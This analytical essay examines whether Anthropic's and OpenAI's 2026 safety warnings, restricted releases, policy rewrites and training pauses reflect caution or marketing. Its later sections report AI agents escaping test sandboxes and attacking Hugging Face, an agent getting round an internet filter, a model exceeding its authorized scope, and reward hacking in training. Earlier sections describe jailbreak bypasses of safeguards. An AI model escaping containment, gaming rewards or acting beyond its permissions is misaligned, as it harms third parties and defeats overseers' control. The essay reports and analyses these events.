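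Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. Valletta Software's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told the White House. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again from July 1 with a new classifier aimed at that technique.

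### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it published a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and withheld the largest one because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. But OpenAI had no paying users of its models in 2019, so the warning could not have sold tokens, though it may have helped interest investors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was one of the researchers behind GPT-2.

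### The critics' charges

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic had not proved its claims about Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not check most of them in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, omits details of the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched. It acknowledges that this makes some of its claims "difficult to verify".

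For some of the flaws, Anthropic published a hash instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and changing the document changes the fingerprint. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws also rests on extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic sends the most severe reports to human reviewers, so those 198 may not be typical of the rest.

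The public announcement was also more dramatic than the technical account. It featured a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times. Carlini and colleagues add that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized claims about large language models, dismissed the announcement as hype. His complaint is about the size of the advance, which outside tests can help measure.

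Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Axios reports that by June OpenAI had a similar policy, giving unrestricted access to its most capable hacking models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies. Altman could still be right about Anthropic, but his charge would then apply to OpenAI too.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) accuses the whole AI industry of using warnings as marketing. Its example is GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI reported the model's tests and failures. The card contains a frightening story that people still repeat, but it leaves out the prompts and other help that humans gave the model. The essay suggests that companies volunteer such stories because the stories are the best advertising available. The example is persuasive because the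 missing details made GPT-4 look more independent than it was.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues that warnings also help developers attract investment and favourable regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made the point about regulation more harshly in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford.

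Amodei replied in a public statement that month. He said that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but a weaker one where larger rivals are concerned, because the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and Anthropic already had one.

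The events of June are also evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, because a company that had captured its regulator would not expect to lose its best product for more than two weeks. Anthropic may still hope for rules that favour it in the long run, but in this case the government's fear of its model cost it sales.

Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes comments to the BBC by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who calls the warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Tests of a model's hacking skills can address whether the claims are substantiated, but not whether they distract from other harms, because a developer can warn accurately about one danger and neglect others.

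### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

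This is good evidence that the danger was real, because AISI doesn't sell models. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also did not check Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of unknown flaws. And with only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

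On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, as Willison noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

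The result makes Anthropic's warning more credible. If two companies can build a model that takes over a simulated network, Anthropic did not invent the danger for publicity. But the result also makes Mythos Preview less exceptional. Anthropic had presented it as too risky for general release, and three weeks later a rival was selling a model that scored about as well.

Part of the explanation is that the AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the Glasswing partners were using. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

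The most thorough outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, because an attacker needs both. To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

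Anthropic's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had just given many companies free credits to look for flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

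Epoch concludes that the claims were not just hype, which seems right for exploits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, plays down the advance in *The AI Security Landscape*, describing the hacking skills of current models as part of a long-standing trend. The two views differ less than they seem to. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a leading model that was merely on the trend would match it by about November. Anthropic's case for urgency depended on rivals catching up soon, and it expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

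### Why Anthropic held the model back

Even if the danger was real, Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview to gain publicity or because it lacked the machines to serve a large model to everyone. Each explanation predicts somewhat different behaviour.

| | If the reason was caution | If it was marketing | If it was scarce computing capacity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A wait until the safeguards work | A general sale while people are still talking about the model | A wait until there are enough machines | General release after nine weeks |
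| Price | Free or cheap for defenders | Free trials, then a premium price | High, to limit use | $100 million in credits, then $25 and $125; Fable 5 at $10 and $50 |
| Disclosure | Private reports to software makers, and outside testing | Dramatic claims with few unflattering details | No need to mention danger | Details of patched flaws only, outside testing, some weaknesses admitted |
| Later release | Dangerous uses blocked, even if that loses sales | As few restrictions as possible | In stages, as capacity grows | Dangerous uses blocked; subscribers given temporary access |

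Capacity was clearly short by June. Anthropic immediately gave customers who pay by the token full access to Fable 5. Subscribers could use it only until June 22, and would then have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore their access. A company short of machines would naturally give priority to customers who pay by the token. The high price of Mythos Preview also fits a shortage, as does the drop to less than half that price when Anthropic released Fable 5.

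But scarcity does not explain why Anthropic refused customers who would have paid $125 per million tokens. It could have let anyone buy at that price, or raised the price further, and it had no need to give away $100 million of usage. (At the 15% serving cost estimated from the prospectus, those credits would cost Anthropic only about $15 million, though a model this large may be more expensive to run.)

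Caution explains who got access and which uses Anthropic blocked better than marketing does. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted release, so Anthropic may have had others. Fable 5's classifiers also had a commercial cost. Anthropic admitted that they would catch harmless requests, and for most work in biology and chemistry it was selling customers a weaker model than they had asked for. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the classifiers were still in place in November, although the company had made the biology classifier more precise.

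The timing is the weakest part of the case for caution. Anthropic wrote on June 2 that nobody had developed the necessary safeguards and on June 9 that its own were "robust enough for a general release". It had presumably been testing them for weeks, and testers in an external bounty programme had already spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, without finding one. Perhaps Anthropic meant on June 2 that nobody had safeguards that were precise as well as strong, and then settled for strong ones that blocked too much. But it disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Amazon's researchers found their narrower bypass within days.

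Anthropic disputed how serious that bypass was, saying the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. That may well be true, but the release date still looks like a compromise between safety and competition. A company guided only by caution would probably have given AISI more time. GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April, and Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could".

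Marketing is the hardest motive to test, because a cautious company would also have announced the model so that software makers knew why thousands of reports were coming. The choice of examples and the 12 well-known names at the top of the announcement, including Anthropic's, do suggest that Anthropic wanted attention. But it is normal to want attention for a real danger, and this doesn't explain why Anthropic then turned customers away for nine weeks. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic restricted access out of caution, scarce capacity affected the price, and the company's communications staff used both effectively in its publicity.

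### Safety as a commercial strategy

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic's belief in the danger is commercially powerful because it is sincere. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he argues that developers risk becoming interchangeable suppliers as cheap open models catch up. To avoid this, they need a direct relationship with users, usage data, and the best researchers, and Anthropic can pursue all three in the name of safety.

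Thompson's examples come from the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data it had promised some businesses it would not keep. It said it needed the data to detect attacks and would not train models on it. Thompson pointed out that such data is extremely valuable for training and suspected that Anthropic would eventually use it for that purpose.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction that made it less useful for building rival advanced models. The company was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but slowing down competitors is also good for its business. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it replaced the hidden restriction with an open one, which passes such requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the customer.

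Thompson thinks researchers join Anthropic because they can build the most powerful technology in the world and feel responsible while doing it. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right. He respects and fears this, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

If this argument is right, accusing Anthropic of cynicism misses the problem. Sincere staff would pass any test of sincerity, and the company would still tend to find that safety requires whatever is profitable. But the theory is hard to disprove, because a safety measure that makes money counts as confirmation, and one that loses money can be explained as building a reputation worth more later.

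Thompson's prediction about data is easier to check, and so far the opposite has happened. By November, eligible business customers could use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic was also preparing a system that monitors prompts stored on the customer's machines. A company looking for an excuse to collect training data would have little reason to build one.

### Whether warnings raise demand

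A warning about hacking can directly increase sales, because the product that creates the danger also protects against it. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further through the simulated attack the more tokens it used, up to the test's limit of 100 million. The writer Drew Breunig concluded from this that, to be safe, a defender has to spend more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (cited in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

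Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced hacking tools. If 100,000 of them each paid for one search of that size, they would spend about $2 billion, or about 12% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. They would probably have to repeat the search because attackers' models keep improving.

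Anthropic has used the danger to promote a product. In a June 2 post, it warns that rivals may soon release similar models without safeguards, which would make attacks more frequent and less predictable. It then recommends Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Claude Security now runs on that model too. These materials don't show how many customers bought Claude Security because of the danger. The recommendation is also reasonable advice from a company that believes attacks are coming.

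Anthropic's total revenue is much less useful as evidence. It more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, which began six days before the announcement. Hardly any of that growth can have come from the models Anthropic was warning about, because Mythos Preview went to a small number of organizations with free credits and Fable 5 was on sale for about three days that quarter. The warnings may have attracted customers to Anthropic's other models, but better programming tools and the fashion for high token use were attracting them anyway. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable 5 came back.

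In a 1996 study, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes. This is at most an analogy for selling AI models to businesses, which, unlike a curious viewer, have to justify the bill and may worry about putting a dangerous model near their own systems. A developer's warning more plausibly affects businesses by convincing them that the model is good at difficult technical work.

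Warnings can also put customers off. Some businesses whose data Anthropic had promised not to keep presumably disliked the 30-day rule, and anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 in its first three days lost access to the model without notice. One would have to subtract the business lost this way from any extra sales before concluding that the warnings made money.

### How a warning can be true, sincere and profitable

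A locksmith who warns a street that burglars have a new tool may be right and may be worried about the neighbours, and he will probably sell more locks. The extra sales would not show that the tool doesn't exist or that he made it up to make money.

The connection is even closer for AI developers, because the same ability makes a model both dangerous and valuable. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which are what most of Anthropic's business customers pay for. Carlini and colleagues did not train it specifically to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern in other companies' models. Anthropic could therefore hardly warn honestly that a model can break into an operating system without also telling customers that it is excellent at programming.

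That July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made the general danger harder to dismiss, though the attack involved different models. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, mostly in choosing what to warn about. It gains from publicizing dangers that make its models look capable, and much less from publicizing faults that make them look unreliable or badly controlled.

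Anthropic has disclosed some faults of that kind. Carlini and colleagues report a case in which Mythos Preview found a flaw but could not turn it into a working exploit, and the launch post for Fable 5 mentions AISI's progress towards a jailbreak. Such admissions do the company little harm when the rest of the document is impressive. A harder test is whether a developer would disclose a danger that it can deal with only by stopping work or refusing a sale.

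## Pause pledges, paused training and refused sales in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its written promise to stop work if it could not make its models safe enough. Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training anyway, and Anthropic lost the US military as a customer because it would not change its terms.

### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the company's safety framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Anthropic tested its models for certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A model with any of these abilities needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and Anthropic planned an ASL-4 for more dangerous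 models.

If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw the model from sale. It also promised to pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. The original 2023 version was vaguer, and PC Gamer quotes it as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

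A footnote weakened the promise. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. The company would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception was broader than the one in the 2023 version, which allowed only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

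### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It turns more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

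Anthropic still has to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and it must match them before continuing. Neither duty applies if a careless rival is close behind. Like any company, Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026).

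Williams and Freund say the main change is where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, it started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or it is clearly ahead. Williams and Freund were less alarmed than other critics, partly because the policy had always included the exception and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

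### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not establish when a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also lost interest in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

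These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund report another reason for the change, which bears directly on conflicts of interest. Under the old policy, a company that found its model had crossed a threshold had to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to find this. Removing the penalty makes it easier for the company to be honest about the danger, but also removes the restraint that the penalty imposed.

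The timing looks bad, because relaxing a rule just before it costs money is one sign that revenue affects safety decisions. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

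But crossing this threshold would not have stopped sales. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also been arguing for it for about a year. Anthropic was probably removing a constraint it expected to become expensive, rather than reacting to a particular lost sale. Either a wish for revenue or a sincere fear of falling behind would explain that.

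Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke a commitment to pause. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not to let that interfere much with its business plans. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Although the footnote is a fair answer to someone who read the whole document, it is a poor one for people who relied on what employees said.

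Williams and Freund conclude that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise one would not follow. They value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which also explain why it went ahead with a model. They add that the company sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not the reports.

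OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
- It would announce the adjustment publicly.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
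- It would keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause, among other parts of the update. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it would do so just after a rival's release, when it would lose the most sales by holding back. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about its delays in August and September 2026.

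### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had meant to seal the agents off from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In an independent investigation published on August 26, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

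OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards high-scoring answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

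OpenAI's other reason for caution was Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

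OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. By then the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI began rolling the model out on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, and OpenAI relied on further layers of safeguards to catch those.

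OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. On $1 billion of monitored computing, that would be $200 million. Because this expense recurs, unlike that of a two-week pause, the monitoring may well end up costing more than the pause did.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling its existing models at falling prices and was preparing to train and serve larger ones. In the same newsletter where it discussed pacing its development, OpenAI announced that it had joined a computing project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, more than twice the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026.

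### Anthropic's quieter pauses

On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which had slowed down, with Anthropic, which had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Anthropic disclosed on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had also stopped some training. In three incidents, Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests because an outside testing company had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own hacking tests. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement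 learning on those models for several weeks, but kept Claude on sale throughout. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, although some tasks were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

The two statements are compatible because Anthropic paused only part of its training. But a company that used restraint mainly as advertising would probably have announced its pause before its rival did. Because the rival announced first, Nolan (2026) presented Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause.

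Anthropic had also paused or discarded work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun earning rewards through tricks instead of doing the task. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and put those back only after repair. Also in April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

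Three months of work by 150 engineers cost about $19 million at $500,000 a year each, the salary in Jensen Huang's example. Postponing features may have cost Anthropic more, but it still launched Opus 4.7 that same April. It also had commercial reasons to do the work, because tasks that reward cheating produce models that cheat customers, and anyone who stole a model would take Anthropic's most valuable property.

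Anthropic admits that in this effort it paid too little attention to tests run by outside companies, where the three incidents occurred. It later added that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got round an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents that summer. Both accounts could be right,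 since a new failure matters more after several earlier ones. OpenAI gave no date for resuming but said it first had to be confident that it had additional safeguards.

Three days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October.

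OpenAI had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its "most aligned model to date", partly because of a test in which models could attack the systems around them instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. If the later model then failed on alignment, a developer cannot assume that each version will be at least as safe as the last. OpenAI's decision was better than its behaviour in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts.

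The lost revenue is hard to estimate. If GPT-6.1 Astra had raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, each month without it would cost the company roughly $210 million to $290 million at the run rates reported in 2026. The true loss is probably smaller, because many customers who would have used it will use GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI also kept launching products. It released two cheaper GPT-6 models on September 22, two days after the agent got around the filter.

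| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Still on sale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks and growing exposure to attack | Changes to training tasks; most new product features | About a month for the tasks; until early summer for most teams | Claude, including the new Opus 4.7 | About 150 engineers reassigned |
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face incident; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until August 28 | ChatGPT and existing models | "Great cost", no sum; monitoring adds about 20% |
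| Anthropic, August | Unauthorized access during hacking tests | Outside hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of the training | Claude | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | Agent that got round an internet filter | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | ChatGPT and released models | No figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorized scope in tests | Public release planned for October | Shelved | GPT-6 Astra | No figure |

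### How much the pauses cost

These decisions are hard to explain as marketing alone. A company that only wanted to look careful could publish warnings while it kept training and selling its models. The strongest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a fault it had found in its own tests.

Most of the pauses, however, began after something had gone wrong. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company's systems faces lawsuits and government attention, so it would want to fix the problem even if it cared only about money. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to stop a dangerous model before it did any damage, and the company's April freeze comes closest to doing that.

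The pauses were also cheap for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went on training, research and its own use of Claude, as in the first half, those uses cost about $500 million a week. Leaving a tenth of that computing capacity idle for three weeks would waste about $150 million, or 0.9% of the quarter's revenue, and Anthropic could probably have used it for something else. Neither company has had to choose between a long pause and paying its computing bills, so these pauses are poor evidence of what either would do if it had to.

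### The contract Anthropic would not change

In July 2025, Anthropic announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. During negotiations in early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused.

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night and said it contained similar limits.

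The $200 million contract was small, at about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was a bigger threat, because military suppliers might have to stop using Claude too. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

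Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in the US App Store that weekend, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Most of that growth had other causes, and it doesn't show how many military suppliers avoided the company.

In some ways this refusal is better evidence of restraint than the pauses. Anthropic knew roughly what the contract was worth, no accident had forced it to refuse, and the customer was powerful enough to punish it. But these limits had become part of the company's public identity, so giving way would have hurt its credibility with staff and customers. The dispute was also about what a customer may do with a model, not whether the model is safe to build.

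Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand on February 26, two days after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. By refusing, Anthropic kept a promise and lost a customer. If it had also kept the pause pledge, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. This suggests that Anthropic will give up some sales for its principles but is much less willing to fall behind, perhaps because it believes that its influence on safety depends on keeping up.

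### Why neither company wants to pause alone

To examine Anthropic's argument about competition, suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or continue. In each cell of this table, the first number is the outcome's value to developer A and the second is its value to developer B. The numbers are illustrative and include the value of safety as well as money.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
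| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. But if B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so A also continues. Two developers who both want to pause can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

How much trust they need depends on what a developer gains by continuing while its rival pauses. Call that gain *t*, which is 2 in the table, and let *q* be the probability that B pauses. A expects 3*q* from pausing and *tq* + (1 − *q*) from continuing. Pausing is better when

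*q* > 1/(4 − *t*)

With *t* at 2, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause. With *t* at 2.5, the threshold rises to 67%. If *t* is above 3, A does better by continuing whether or not B pauses, so trust no longer helps. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty for continuing would produce a pause.

Revenue raises *t*. When customers can switch suppliers with little or no notice, a developer that continues while its rival pauses can take the rival's business, and a developer with large fixed computing bills badly needs that business. Two developers could sincerely prefer a joint pause while small, but stop preferring it after signing long data-centre contracts.

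Trust is also harder when there are more rivals. If A has five rivals and each is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is only 33%. For that chance to reach 50%, each rival would have to be about 87% likely to pause.

The table exaggerates the danger of a short pause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks without waiting for other developers, and Anthropic paused some for several weeks, yet both remained competitors. The argument that pausing is dangerous is much stronger for a year-long pause than for a month-long one.

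### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On September 12, Dario Amodei argued publicly for joint restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the developers, then that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally that countries cooperate. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own.

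This order fits the table. A developer will not trust a rival's pause unless somebody can check it, so evaluators with inside access could raise *q*. An agreement with penalties would lower *t*. Cooperation between countries would bring in developers that an American agreement could not reach.

AI developers are far from agreeing to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Anthropic can therefore reasonably expect at least one major rival to continue.

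Critics object that Anthropic is asking everyone to slow down but isn't slowing down itself. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Fable 5.2 in November, and it aims to double its computing power in 2027. One defence, based on the table, is that a developer loses by pausing alone if it expects its rivals to continue. But every developer can sincerely blame its rivals in this way, and if they all do, none of them slows down.

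The defence also suits Anthropic's finances, so outsiders have reason to ask for more than an essay. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for regulation if the real problem is collective. They also suggest promises it could keep without falling behind, such as a minimum budget or staffing level for its safety goals.

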